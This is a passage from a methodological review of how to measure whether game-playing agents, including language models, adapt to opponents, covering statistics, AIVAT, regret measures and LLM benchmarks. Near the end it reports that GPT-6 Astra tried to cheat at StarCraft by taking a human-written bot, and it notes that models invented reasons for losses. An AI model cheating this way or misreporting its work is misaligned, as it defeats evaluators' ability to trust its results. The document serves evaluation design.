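3. The difference between two independent estimates has an interval √2 times as wide as either one, or about ±20.
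4. Against a single opponent, GPT-5.2 played a ninth of these hands, which makes the interval three times as wide again, or about ±59.

An uncertainty of ±20 BB/100 is as large as the gap between GPT-5.2 and Grok 4. According to Provost and colleagues, strong professionals win around 5 BB/100, so GPT-5.2 could improve by several times that over a match without the comparison detecting it. Narrowing the interval to ±5 would take about 2.8 million hands from GPT-5.2 alone. Fitting a straight line through all 100 hand numbers, instead of comparing two quarters, would narrow the interval by only about 8%.

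This calculation assumes that results vary equally at the start and end of a match, that swings are the same size against every opponent, and that the results of different hands are uncorrelated. The last assumption is the most doubtful. If GPT-5.2 does well throughout some matches and badly throughout others, those differences cancel when early hands are subtracted from late ones, and the true interval is narrower than ±20. If it figures out its opponent's strategy in some matches but not others, the interval is wider. The interval could be calculated directly from the released hands.

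A better test of adaptation would be to play another 180,000 hands with GPT-5.2's history hidden while its opponents keep theirs. The interval for the difference between the two runs would be about ±10, because the comparison uses every hand. This test would also detect adaptation that was complete by hand 10, which a comparison of quarters would mostly miss.

The drawback is cost. Provost and colleagues paid $1,915 for 5,000 hands by GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting. At that price, 180,000 hands would cost about $69,000, and giving the model a record of up to 99 earlier hands would cost more.

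### Removing luck from the score

Testers can also make each hand more informative by removing some of the luck from its result.

Game Arena uses duplicate deals, in which each model plays both sides, so neither gets better cards overall. Some luck remains because the models may bet differently with the same cards and choose some actions at random.

The published intervals seem to show little benefit from this. GPT-5.2's interval implies a standard deviation of about 15 big blinds a hand. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) reports about 13 for computer players at the same game and stack size, with no correction for luck. The language models may have played bigger pots. Another possible reason is that Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues calculated the intervals by resampling whole matches. If they resampled the two mirrored matches separately, the calculation ignored that good cards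 in one are bad cards in the other.

A tester could also make an early-versus-late comparison more precise by varying the order of the deals between matches, so that each deal comes up equally often early and late.

Paired seeds reduce the effect of luck by giving two agents the same random events against the same opponent. Suppose the rock-paper-scissors bot starts to favor paper, and one agent switches from rock to scissors after 10 rounds and another after 13. The faster agent earns 2.4 points more on average. If the bot's random moves differ between the two 100-round matches, the difference between the agents' scores has a standard deviation of about 11 points, much larger than the faster agent's advantage. If the bot makes the same moves against both, their payoffs differ only in the three rounds where they play different moves, and the standard deviation falls to about 2.5. The tester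 then needs about a twentieth as many matches to detect this advantage.

Pairing works this well only if the opponent's moves do not depend on the agent. Xie and colleagues point out that using the same random seeds for their programs did not produce identical matches, because the language model's choices were random and the programs reacted to them.

AIVAT (action-informed value assessment tool) adjusts the result of each hand for luck, using a value function that estimates how much each situation in the game is worth to a player. Suppose a player wins 10 big blinds with a pair of aces, and the value function estimates that aces are worth 4 big blinds more than the average starting hand. AIVAT subtracts 4 and credits the player with 6. It makes a similar correction for each card dealt later.

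The tester knows the probability of every card, so these corrections average to zero in the long run. A poor value function therefore removes less of the luck but does not bias the estimate.

If the tester also knows the probabilities of a player's actions, AIVAT corrects for the luck in those choices too. It also averages the result over all the cards the player could have held, given how it acted. With the scissors-heavy bot, the tester can use a simple version of this idea by recording the expected payoff of 0.4 whenever the agent plays rock, instead of the actual +1, 0 or −1. This removes all the luck in the bot's moves.

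Burch and colleagues proved that the method is unbiased. In two-player no-limit hold'em, it reduced the standard deviation from about 26 chips a hand to about 8, so a tester needs about a tenth as many hands for the same precision. Correcting for the cards alone reduced it to about 21, which saves about a third of the hands.

AIVAT needs the strategy of at least one player. Without it, AIVAT can correct only for the cards, which for Game Arena would narrow the estimated ±20 to about ±16. Language models usually return an action without the probabilities behind it, so matches between two language models are a difficult case. Provost and colleagues can use the full method because they know how their own program plays, and so can a tester who writes the opponent's strategy. AIVAT is less effective against flawed opponents because its value function usually comes from equilibrium play. In Leduc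 hold'em, it removed 99.8% of the standard deviation when two equilibrium players met. When an equilibrium player met one that called or raised at random, it removed 75% if the tester knew the equilibrium player's strategy and 48% if the tester knew only the random player's.

The tester must choose the value function before seeing the results. In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) took 10,000 hands from Pluribus's matches against professionals and adjusted the value function to make the estimates vary as little as possible on those hands. Every player, human or machine, then appeared to win more than 200 BB/100, which is impossible in a zero-sum game. By adjusting it for statistical significance instead, they could make the same player appear to be a clear winner or a clear loser. The original analysis of those matches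 used a value function fixed in advance and was sound. Pluribus had lost money over the experiment, but AIVAT showed that it had outplayed the professionals.

### Counting matches, not rounds

To measure adaptation speed, a tester needs the average payoff in a short window of rounds, and each match supplies only one such window. Against the scissors-heavy bot, the payoff from rock has a standard deviation of 0.8 a round. Over M matches, the average payoff in a 10-round window has a standard error of

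0.8 / √(10 × M)

Reducing the standard error for a 10-round window to 0.05 takes about 26 matches. One long match cannot replace them, because a 1,000-round match gives a standard error of 0.025 for the average over the whole match but 0.25 for any 10-round window.

The figure of 26 assumes that the agent behaves the same way in every match. Suppose that, in a window after the bot's switch, the agent has adapted in half the matches and earns 0.4 a round, but still loses 0.4 a round in the other half. Rounds within a match then tend to go well or badly together. With 26 matches, treating all 260 rounds as independent gives a standard error of 0.055, but the true value is 0.093. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take about 90 matches. Scoring each move by its expected payoff would lower this only to 64, because the remaining variation comes from real differences in how the agent behaved.

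Resampling whole matches deals with this problem without a formula. The tester draws matches at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original test, keeping all the rounds of each match. The tester then calculates the result of interest, such as the late payoff minus the early payoff, and repeats the process several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results forms the confidence interval.

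Xie and colleagues used this method, with 5,000 draws for their main comparisons. They note that their intervals describe variation between matches, not between training runs, so a second agent trained in the same way might perform differently. With mirrored deals, the tester should draw the two matches as a pair.

Resampling does not help when there are very few matches to draw from. Caen et al. tested StratFormer, their poker agent, in three trials of 3,000 hands against each opponent. They calculated each 95% interval as the average gain over an equilibrium player plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. That factor is right when the standard error is estimated from many trials. Three trials give an unreliable estimate, so the correct factor, from the t-distribution, is 4.30. An interval calculated with 1.96 contains the true value only about 81% of the time.

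The table recalculates the intervals with 4.30. All figures are in big blinds per hand.

| Opponent | Gain | Published interval | Recalculated interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises almost constantly, strong | +0.821 | ±0.074 | ±0.162 | Clear gain |
| Plays many hands and raises often, strong | +0.193 | ±0.030 | ±0.066 | Clear gain |
| Raises almost constantly, mild | +0.173 | ±0.031 | ±0.068 | Clear gain |
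| Rarely raises, strong | +0.139 | ±0.011 | ±0.024 | Clear gain |
| Plays few hands and rarely raises, mild | +0.071 | ±0.026 | ±0.057 | Clear gain |
| Folds too often, strong | +0.084 | ±0.045 | ±0.099 | Unclear |
| Plays few hands and rarely raises, strong | +0.046 | ±0.038 | ±0.083 | Unclear |
| Calls too often, strong | +0.013 | ±0.102 | ±0.224 | Unclear |
| Plays many hands and raises often, mild | −0.020 | ±0.050 | ±0.110 | Unclear |
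| Folds too often, mild | −0.021 | ±0.025 | ±0.055 | Unclear |
| Rarely raises, mild | −0.058 | ±0.050 | ±0.110 | Unclear |
| Calls too often, mild | −0.171 | ±0.025 | ±0.055 | Clear loss |

This leaves five clear gains and one clear loss among the 12 opponents. The published intervals imply seven gains and two losses, although the paper's text reports six significant gains.

The equilibrium player's results give a separate check on luck. The test opponents differ from equilibrium play only where it mixes between actions, and those actions all earn the same against an equilibrium player. The equilibrium player should therefore have earned the same against every opponent, but its measured results ranged from −0.047 to +0.041, with a standard deviation of about 0.03. The paired deals should cancel some of this luck, but gains of a few hundredths of a big blind are still unreliable.

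A better design would split the same 9,000 hands into 30 matches of 300. This would reduce the t-multiplier for a 95% confidence interval from 4.30 to 2.05, and StratFormer can process only about 375 hands at once anyway. The clear gains show that StratFormer beat the equilibrium player against those opponents, but not that it learned how to do so during the match. Because its weights are fixed, a tester could easily check whether it did by replacing its record of the current opponent with a record of a different one.

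## Testing language models

Researchers built most of the agents in the earlier sections for a single game. A general-purpose language model can play almost any game from a written description of the rules, and it can learn during a match and between matches. Few tests of either kind of learning include the controls described in the previous section. Game Arena's poker win rates, for instance, could reflect either adaptation or fixed skill. Newer models have also replaced most of the ones tested.

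### Knowing the opponent without exploiting it

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) distinguishes between what a model has seen, what it estimates about the opponent and which move it picks. The study used three open-weight models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, because its method needs access to the network's internal values. In one game, each player has two moves, the payoffs are random, and the opponent chooses its moves with fixed probabilities.

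The model's estimate of the opponent was measured in two ways, by asking the model directly and by training a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts the opponent's probabilities from the network's internal activity just before it picks a move. The probe was more accurate than the model's own answers for four of the five hidden quantities tested across three games. For the opponent's move probabilities, however, a linear formula that used only the information in the prompt was nearly as accurate as the probe. The network's activity therefore held little more information about these probabilities than a count of the opponent's moves would give, although such a count is enough to exploit a fixed opponent.

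The models often failed to use even that information. An agent that played optimally on the probe's estimates would have earned more in about 95% of games. Writing the estimates into the prompt affected the models' choices more than their internal estimates did, but it didn't consistently raise their payoffs. Suppose, for example, that a model playing rock-paper-scissors correctly estimates that the bot plays 20% rock, 20% paper and 60% scissors, but counters each move only as often as the bot plays it, with 60% rock, 20% paper and 20% scissors. It earns an average of 0.16 a round, while always playing rock would earn 0.4, and a test of its estimate alone would miss this error.

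The 95% figure counts games, so it does not measure how much the models lost. The prompt may also have contributed. The models were asked for a single letter, which left little room to work out a reply, and were warned that players may adapt, although this opponent never did. A model that relied on this warning would have had reason to discount old rounds.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, compared several versions of a language-model agent in three small games: Leduc hold'em, the bluffing game Liar's Dice and the bidding game Goofspiel. Each version played each game 360 times, with 30 consecutive games in each seat against each of six fixed opponents. The table gives the average payoff per game.

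| Agent | Leduc hold'em | Liar's Dice | Goofspiel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain language model | 0.778 | 0.217 | 1.444 |
| With an estimate of the opponent's style | 0.928 | 0.200 | 2.050 |
| With the equilibrium strategy as advice | 0.953 | 0.394 | 1.411 |
| With both, plus lessons from earlier games | 1.139 | 0.494 | 2.744 |
| Near-equilibrium program, no language model | 0.914 | 0.367 | 1.081 |

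In Leduc hold'em and Liar's Dice, the plain model won money but earned less than a program that ignores its opponent, so its winnings are not evidence that it exploited its opponents. Adding an estimate of the opponent's style helped in Goofspiel but made no clear difference in Liar's Dice, where each figure has a standard error of about 0.05. The full system beat near-equilibrium play in all three games, but it needs an equilibrium strategy to start from, so it is limited to games small enough to solve.

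Chen and colleagues also found that the plain model's estimate of the chance of an opponent's move could range from 10% to 90% in an identical situation. In rock-paper-scissors, a model that put scissors at 90% would play rock, and one that put it at 10%, with the rest split evenly, would play paper. An agent like this can change its play without having learned anything, so a test of adaptation should run the same prompt several times to measure how much the play varies when the prompt stays the same.

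### A notebook at the poker table

*Poker Arena* (Singla, Garg and Singh, 2026) seated seven models at one table for 50 sessions of 20 hands of no-limit Texas hold'em. Each model started every session with $1,000 in chips. After every hand, each model read a summary and could rewrite its private notes, up to 16,000 characters. Aliases hid the models' identities. Overall, Claude Opus 4.6 won $15,730 and Grok 4 won $3,705. The other five had net losses, including $12,558 for Kimi K2.

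Every session in this tournament began with an empty notebook, so the models had 20 hands to learn about six opponents. To see whether longer memory helps, Singla and colleagues ran ten more pairs of sessions, one with notes from an earlier session and one without. With the notes, GPT-5.4's result was $115 a session higher, Kimi's was $109 lower and Claude's was $43 lower, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The 95% interval for the change in GPT-5.4's result runs from about -$36 to +$265.

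Singla and colleagues conclude that persistent memory helps some models and hurts others, but two features of the design weaken that conclusion. The experiment covered only 600 hands, or 30 sessions, so all seven models apparently had notes or went without them at the same time. Chips won by one player come from the others, so the changes in the seven models' winnings must then add up to zero, and some models would seem to get worse even if notes improved everyone's play. The aliases also lasted only one session, so a note about one player may have referred to a different model in the next.

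The same study scored each model on nine skills, including adaptability. The adaptability score measures how much a model's style drifted, weighted by how much its profit improved. A player who changes style at random and then receives good cards would look adaptable. A tester could check for this by scoring a program that changes style on a random schedule. Claude won the most chips but ranked fifth on the average of the nine scores. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.57 over seven models, which was not statistically significant.

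### Rewriting a program between rounds

*CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) had eight models write programs that compete with each other. Before each of 15 rounds, a model has up to 30 steps to edit its program. The programs then play, and the logs are added to the model's files for the next round. The model has no memory between rounds except these files, so it must record any lesson in its notes or code. The experiment covered 1,680 tournaments in six games, including poker and a tank battle.

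Yang and colleagues report that even strong models struggle to recover from a loss. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of all rounds but less than a third of those that followed a loss. They suggest that models cannot reconsider a strategy that has failed. But a loss is also evidence that the opponent is strong, so a program that never changes could produce similar results. If it won 95% of rounds against two thirds of its opponents and 25% against the rest, it would win 72% of rounds overall and 33% of those after a loss. To isolate recovery, a tester would have to compare win rates before and after the loss against the same opponent, using a copy of the program frozen after the loss as a control.

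The analysis of how the models worked is stronger evidence. A language model read the records of the editing sessions, and its judgements were checked against human ones on 100 cases. Except for the two Claude Sonnet models, each model made edits unsupported by the logs or its own tests in more than 65% of rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tested its changes in 56% of rounds, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in about 20%. Many models read only the first lines of a log, which often did not cover the decisive moment of the game, and then invented a reason for the loss.

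In a variation with three models playing only Core War, each model could read its opponent's previous program. GPT-5's share of rounds won rose by 7.8 points to 74.6%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell by 1.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 5.5. GPT-5 opened the opponent's code in only 12.8% of rounds, compared with 99.3% for Claude. All three models had the same access, so these changes reflect which models used it better than their opponents and don't measure how much the access itself helped.

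When all agents are rewriting their programs, an agent's win rate against the others can stay level even as they all improve. *CATArena* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by keeping every version. Its agents write programs for gomoku, Texas hold'em, bridge and chess over four rounds, and can read the match logs and each other's code between rounds. Each version then plays against every version by every agent, including those from later rounds. The benchmark measures learning by the slope of a line fitted to an agent's four scores.

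First-round strength and slope were only weakly related. Gemini 2.5 Pro won 25% of its first-round gomoku games and then gained 0.156 a round, while Claude 4 won 90% of its first-round chess games and then lost 0.061 a round. But the slope partly reflects where an agent starts. The agent with the steepest gomoku slope, 0.176, won no games with its first program, so almost any fix would have produced a large gain. Each agent went through the four rounds only once.

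Fu and colleagues then tested learning from an agent's own logs separately from learning from rivals' code. In gomoku, they compared each agent's first program with two alternative versions of its second program.

| Agent | First round | Second round, own logs only | Second round, own logs and rivals' code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.814 | 0.520 | 0.951 |
| Qwen | 0.833 | 0.814 | 0.618 |
| Doubao | 0.716 | 0.039 | 0.598 |
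| GPT | 0.500 | 0.480 | 0.020 |
| DeepSeek | 0.363 | 0.265 | 0.333 |
| Gemini | 0.225 | 0.794 | 0.118 |

Only Claude improved with both sources, and only Gemini improved with its own logs alone. Scores near zero suggest that some programs broke, so the score changes probably reflect coding errors as well as strategy. An agent could have avoided most of the losses by testing the new version against the old one and keeping the better one.

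### What the opponent's code is worth

*RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio et al., 2026) tests how well models can reconstruct an opponent's program from its behaviour. It uses 75 programs that language models wrote for CodeClash, 15 in each of five games. In each of five rounds, a model sees the hidden program play 20 opponents, and it may also write up to five opponents to provoke informative moves. It then submits a program that should behave like the hidden one.

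The submission is scored by giving it and the target program the same situations and measuring how far their actions differ. A score of 72% means the submission removed 72% of the difference between a simple starter program and the target. Scores ranged from 34% for gpt-oss-120b to 72% for GPT-5, and the later GPT-5.5 reached 83% with a more capable coding tool and high reasoning effort. Poker was the easiest game. Designing opponents helped in 16 of 20 combinations of model and game, but the average benefit was small and went mostly to the stronger models.

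This score suits programs that always do the same thing in the same situation. A program with exactly the same probabilities as the scissors-heavy bot would pick a different move from the bot in 56% of rounds, because both choose at random. A program that always plays scissors would score better, differing in only 40% of rounds, even though it misrepresents the bot. For opponents that choose at random, a tester should compare the probabilities of each move.

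In the study's second experiment, the most useful one for adaptation, five models each wrote a program to beat a fixed target and revised it over five rounds. Each model was tested with the rules alone, with the rules and the reconstructed code, and with the rules and the target's true code. All five won most often with the true code, less often with the reconstruction and least often with the rules alone. The gap between the rules-only and true-code results indicates how much knowledge of the opponent could add.

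Having the opponent's true code gave GPT-5 a faster start, but this advantage shrank towards zero over the five rounds because GPT-5 improved from match results alone without any code. The advantage lasted for DeepSeek-v3.2 and Grok-4.1-fast, because they barely improved without the code.

Rahmani and colleagues also report that each model gained more from having code against targets it had beaten less often without it. Part of this pattern is automatic, because the gain is the win rate with the code minus the win rate without it. An unlucky result without the code therefore lowers that win rate and raises the gain. If the two win rates were unrelated and equally variable, the correlation between the win rate without the code and the gain would be −0.71. The reported correlations for the true code range from −0.41 to −0.81.

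These results may not extend to poker, which the experiment left out, or to targets that the models had reconstructed less well, since the 20 targets were the five best reconstructed in each of four games. The models were instructed to prefer a robust program to a narrow exploit, which probably reduced the measured value of knowing the true code. The number of tournaments is unclear. Five models, three conditions, 20 targets and three repetitions make 900, but the main text reports 540 and the appendix 720.

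### Climbing ladders of human programs

The models named so far predate the late-2026 generation. *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?*, an October 2026 study from Tsinghua University, tests Claude Opus 5.5 and other agents. Its 12 games come from the university's annual programming contest, and the opponents are 1,920 archived programs, mostly written by human contestants. Each agent may request 128 small matches against opponents of its choice, with full replays, and 16 evaluations against the game's whole field. Opus 5.5 finished first in six of the 12 games. No agent finished first in the other six, most of which have longer rules. The next best agents finished first in four games.

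These rankings show that agents can use match results to write much better programs, but they probably overstate how well the programs would do against new opponents. Agents are scored against the same opponents they study, and their final score is the best of their evaluations. If 16 versions of a program were equally good, the best score among them would typically be about 1.8 standard errors too high. Reserving some of the human programs for a final test would remove both problems.

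The researchers used GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, to examine what the agents learn from. The table gives its best rank with the standard budget, with three times that budget, and when it studied matches between other players instead of its own.

| Game | Standard budget | Three times the budget | Other players' matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacman* | 1 | – | 1 |
| *AntWar* | 5 | – | 19 |
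| *AntWar2* | 9 | 6 | – |
| *Generals* | 17 | 17 | – |
| *LOTA* | 22 | 22 | – |
| *Miracle* | 26 | 19 | 15 |

In *Miracle*, watching other players' matches helped an agent more than tripling its own experience did, but in *AntWar* it was worse. An agent's own matches contain only the situations that its current strategy leads to, just as an agent that always plays rock cannot tell COPYBOT from a bot that always plays paper. Other players' matches can include strategies the agent would not have tried, but it learns less from them about its own mistakes.

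Practising against only the four strongest programs gave the lowest score in all three games tested, lower than practising against randomly chosen ones. Full replays led to higher scores than win-or-loss results alone in all three games.

In *Dorado*, a game of mining and combat, GLM-5.3 improved its program from rank 41 to rank 2. Its code changes show that the largest gains came from tracking when mines were open, spreading miners across them and concentrating upgrades on two heroes. These are lessons about the game that would help against almost any opponent. Some changes made the program worse, including one that dropped it to rank 46, but the agent went back to its best version each time, which would have helped the gomoku agents above.

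### Practice without an opponent

A model that gets better at a game by practising will improve its results against a particular opponent even if it learns nothing about that opponent. A board game with no opponent shows how large this effect can be. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has models play *Earthborne Rangers*, a card-based board game. The game is obscure enough that models are unlikely to know good strategies from their training text.

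In the first results, published in Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026), scores for Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed flat over 30 playthroughs. The models wrote notes but kept making the same tactical mistakes. They also tried few of the possible starting decks, although the best deck may score twice as much as the worst. A strategy guide written by an experienced player added only 2 to 3.5 objectives out of 21.

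By December, Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* page reported different results. The average frontier model scored above the median of 13 human players, and some runs matched the best humans. To measure learning, Epoch gives a model ten playthroughs, of which only the last two count, and compares the better of those two with the better of two from a run with no practice. Taking the better of two in both conditions gives each the same chance of a lucky result. Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from practice in one setting, and other frontier models gained two to three.

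Epoch AI also banned a card that GPT-6 Astra had learned to use to avoid much of the game's difficulty. The best human player had used the same trick. Discovering it was a real form of learning, but a single trick can dominate a score, and the ban lets the test measure wider improvement. Removing the card barely changed the scores of several other leading models, because they had not worked out how to exploit it.

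Guo, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning*, compared people with agents that learn between games by updating notes or rules. They kept data from 32 people with no recent experience of the games, of whom 12 played Four in a Row, 11 played a small version of Othello and 9 played a game of trapping a cat with walls. Each person completed at least 11 games. Four agent designs played 128 games of each type.

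Each game has an obvious move that is often a mistake. In Othello, beginners tend to flip as many discs as possible, which can leave them with few good moves later. For every move, Guo and colleagues used a solver, a search or a score of the position to compare the player's choice with the obvious one. Between their first three games and their last three, all 12 Four in a Row players came to choose the solver's best column more often, and 10 of the 11 Othello players improved in positions where one move was clearly best. The evidence is weaker on some measures, such as the number of moves Othello players kept available to themselves, which rose for seven of the 11, a result that chance would produce about a quarter of the time.

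The agents improved in short bursts and then lost the gains. They stored sensible principles, such as checking for threats, but applied them inconsistently and sometimes misjudged where a piece would land. This resembles the gap that Sobotka and colleagues found between estimates and moves. The main text does not name the language model behind the agents, so it is hard to know whether a late-2026 model would do better, though the results from *Earthborne Rangers* suggest it might.

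None of the people or agents in this study had to identify an opponent's habits, so the results concern learning a game. Giving players equal practice against different opponents, as the control in the Minecraft experiment in the previous section did, would separate learning the game from learning an opponent's habits.

### Familiar games and suggestive prompts

As with the rock-paper-scissors bots, a language model may have learned a game's common strategies from its training text. To check for this, Fu and colleagues changed the rules of five of their tasks, for example by reversing the ranking of hands in Texas hold'em so that memorised strategies fail. First-round scores then varied more, partly because some agents could not produce a working strategy, but the measure of improvement still distinguished between the agents.

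Sobotka and colleagues used random payoffs, which are an easier precaution for small games. They also found that models tend to favour certain letters when moves have labels such as A and B, which partly explained the models' poor choices. If a model always picks A and the tester has labelled rock as A, it earns 0.4 a round against the scissors-heavy bot without learning anything. Rotating the labels so that A stands for rock, paper and scissors equally often brings its average score to 0.

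Prompts can prescribe the behaviour that a test is supposed to measure. Game Arena's poker prompt tells models to play an equilibrium strategy by default, so a model that rarely adapts may only be following instructions. The experiment with opponents' code has a similar problem, because its prompt asks for a robust program. Running each test with both a neutral prompt and one that asks the model to exploit its opponent would show how much the result depends on the wording, and would help distinguish models that can't adapt from those that adapt only when told to.

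### Limits on memory

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once. If one round of rock-paper-scissors takes 25 tokens (word fragments) to record, the record of a 1,000-round match reaches 25,000 tokens. A model that rereads it before every move processes about 12.5 million tokens in total. This amount of processing is one reason tests use short matches, even though they give agents less to learn from.

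In longer tasks, software periodically replaces the older text with a summary, a step called compaction. Epoch AI found that the timing of compaction can matter as much as practice does. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher when compaction came at 250,000 tokens than when it came near the model's limit, a difference of almost three objectives out of 21. Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower at the earlier setting. Comparing two models at a single setting can therefore favour the model that the setting suits.

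Keeping more history does not always help. Chen and colleagues found that irrelevant past games accounted for most of the variation in their plain model's decisions. But when Rahmani and colleagues cleared the conversation after every round, GPT-5's reconstruction of its opponents fell from 72% to 67%. Summarising only the older parts lowered the cost by 11 to 22% with no measurable loss. An outside audit of Epoch's test found that models filled their notes with anecdotes and left contradictions in them. Reporting the context limit, summarising method and notebook size lets others judge whether an agent failed to learn or lost the information.

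### Copying

An agent that can read files or search for code may take a strategy from someone else. Fu and colleagues allowed this and measured it by comparing each agent's second-round program with its own first program and its rivals' first programs. In Texas hold'em, the Doubao and DeepSeek agents abandoned their own approach and imitated a rival's. Differences between agents' scores in that game also shrank over the rounds, which Fu and colleagues attribute to weaker agents copying stronger ones. Copying an improvement raises an agent's score as quickly as working it out independently would.

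In other tests, copying breaks the rules. *An OpenAI model was caught trying to cheat at StarCraft* (Lane, 2026) reported in October that GPT-6 Astra tried to gain an advantage by taking a human-written bot. Wins with such a bot would measure its programmer's skill, and any improvement after the model obtained it would look like very fast adaptation.

A tester can cut off the agent's access to the internet and to opponents' files, record every file it opens, and compare its programs with known bots. It also helps to change a rule, for example by reversing rock-paper-scissors so that scissors beats rock, rock beats paper and paper beats scissors. An unedited copy of Iocaine Powder would still predict scissors from the scissors-heavy bot and reply with rock, which would now lose 0.4 a round. An agent that understood the program could fix it by changing the replies.

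## Testing against an opponent that also adapts

Most test opponents so far kept one strategy or changed on a schedule. Against an opponent that learns, past wins are a poor predictor of the next game, and how fast an agent adapts matters only relative to how fast its opponent does.

Suppose the rock-paper-scissors bot learns. It still plays one move 60% of the time and the others 20% each, but b rounds after the agent settles on a move, the bot shifts its bias to the move that beats it. The agent then needs a rounds to find the new best response. It loses 0.4 a round during those a rounds and earns 0.4 a round for the next b, so its average payoff is

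0.4 × (b − a) / (b + a)

An agent with a delay of 10 rounds earns 0.2 a round if the bot takes 30 rounds to shift, breaks even if the bot takes 10, and loses 0.13 a round if the bot takes 5. The agent's delay is the same in all three cases, so a test against a learning opponent should report both players' delays.

Some real opponents adapt on their own schedule. The poker program Libratus beat professionals in a match of 120,000 hands. *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* reports that between sessions it computed new responses to the bet sizes its opponents had used most. A professional who found a bet size that Libratus handled badly might have had only until the next session to profit from it.

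### Regret when the opponent reacts

External regret compares the agent's score with what the best single strategy would have scored against the moves the opponent actually made. But an opponent that reacts would have made different moves if the agent had played differently. The comparison can therefore be badly misleading, as in a repeated prisoner's dilemma against Tit-for-Tat, which cooperates in the first round. The payoffs are again 3 points each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 5 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator.

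| Agent | Points over 100 rounds | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 300 | 200 | 0 |
| Always defects | 104 | 0 | 196 |

An agent that cooperates with Tit-for-Tat for 100 rounds earns 300 points. Defecting against the same 100 cooperative moves would have earned 500, so the agent's external regret is 200. But Tit-for-Tat would have answered defection with defection, and an agent that always defected would have earned only 5 + 99 = 104. The defecting agent therefore has lower external regret, even though it earns about a third as much.

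Policy regret replaces the opponent's recorded moves with the replies that the alternative would have drawn:

policy regret = max over x of Σ u(x, opponent's reply to x) − Σ u(xₜ, yₜ)

Here x is a strategy the agent could have kept throughout, u is the agent's expected payoff, and xₜ and yₜ are what the two players actually did in round t. In *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, Arora (2026) defines the opponent's reply as the one it settles into after facing the same strategy for as many games as it remembers.

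An agent cannot guarantee low policy regret against an opponent with unlimited memory. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, the agent might face either an opponent that always cooperates or one that cooperates until the agent first defects and then defects forever. An agent that never defects misses 2 points a round against the first opponent. An agent that defects even once against the second misses about 2 points in every later round. The agent can tell the two apart only by defecting, which permanently ends the second opponent's cooperation.

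An opponent with limited memory eventually forgets an experiment. Arora's algorithm therefore keeps one strategy for a stretch of games so that the opponent's reply can settle, and ends the stretch early if the results contradict its model of the opponent. Its policy regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of games, so the average shortfall per game shrinks towards zero. Similarly, a tester scoring a strategy against an opponent that remembers the last 20 rounds can leave out the first 20 rounds after the agent adopts the strategy.

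Comparing an agent only with fixed strategies can still hide its failure to exploit an adaptive opponent. COPYBOT always plays the move that beats the agent's previous one, so it loses every round to an agent that anticipates this. Any fixed mixture of moves earns at most 0 against COPYBOT, so an agent that plays uniformly at random has almost no external regret and no policy regret over 1,000 rounds, although it could have won about 1,000 points.

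Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, a June paper, define a version that detects this shortfall. In their repeated policy regret, the comparison player may use a different strategy in each round, and each strategy may depend on the history of play. The opponent keeps its own rules for responding to the history, but those rules now respond to the comparison player's moves:

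repeated policy regret = best total that an allowed sequence of strategies would have earned against the opponent's rules − the agent's total

Against COPYBOT, the random player's repeated policy regret is about 1,000.

The word "allowed" is necessary because, without restrictions, regret grows in proportion to match length in the worst case. Liu and colleagues prove that keeping it low requires limits on how much the comparison player's strategy changes over time, as with dynamic regret, and on how far back the comparison player's and the opponent's strategies depend on the history. Neither limit bounds how long the effects of one move can last. If two Tit-for-Tat players meet and one defects by accident, they take turns defecting from then on, although each remembers only one round.

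Even within these limits, the minimisation is hard because changing the strategy in one round alters every later round. Of the paper's three algorithms, one assumes a solver for this problem, one minimises a simpler approximation, and one works directly but needs an opponent that changes strategy slowly. The third algorithm's success therefore again depends on how quickly the opponent adapts relative to the agent.

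The choice of regret measure also affects what agents learn to do. If both players in the prisoner's dilemma keep their external regret low, they end up defecting. On the paper's scale, each then earns 0.2 a round, while two Tit-for-Tat players earn 0.6 each and have low repeated policy regret.

To measure either kind of policy regret, a tester has to play the alternative against a fresh copy of the opponent. This is easy when the opponent is a program but impossible when it is a person, because a person cannot forget the original match.

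### Choosing a strategy by playing practice games

A player may care less about the total score over a match than about which strategy to use in one game that counts. *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (November 2026) studies this choice. The player tests its strategies in practice games and can end the practice at any point. It then commits to one of them for the next game or declines to pick any. The opponent learns from the same practice games.

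Suppose a strategy wins 80% of the time at first because the opponent makes a certain error, and each use multiplies the strategy's chance of winning by 0.99. After 29 practice games, the player will have won about 20, or 70%, but its chance of winning the next game is just under 60%.

The player wants to pick a strategy that still wins at least a target share of games, and to pick one that has fallen below the target no more than, say, 5% of the time. The paper proves that no rule for stopping once the record looks good enough, such as after 20 wins in 25 games, can be both reliable and successful if it uses only the history that both sides share.

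The proof compares an opponent that never changes with one that plays identically until the rule stops and then repairs its weakness. The player sees the same record in both cases, so it picks the strategy equally often. Every pick is wrong against the opponent that makes the repair, so a reliable player can pick the strategy at most 5% of the time. The same limit then applies against the opponent that never changes, where picking the strategy would be right.

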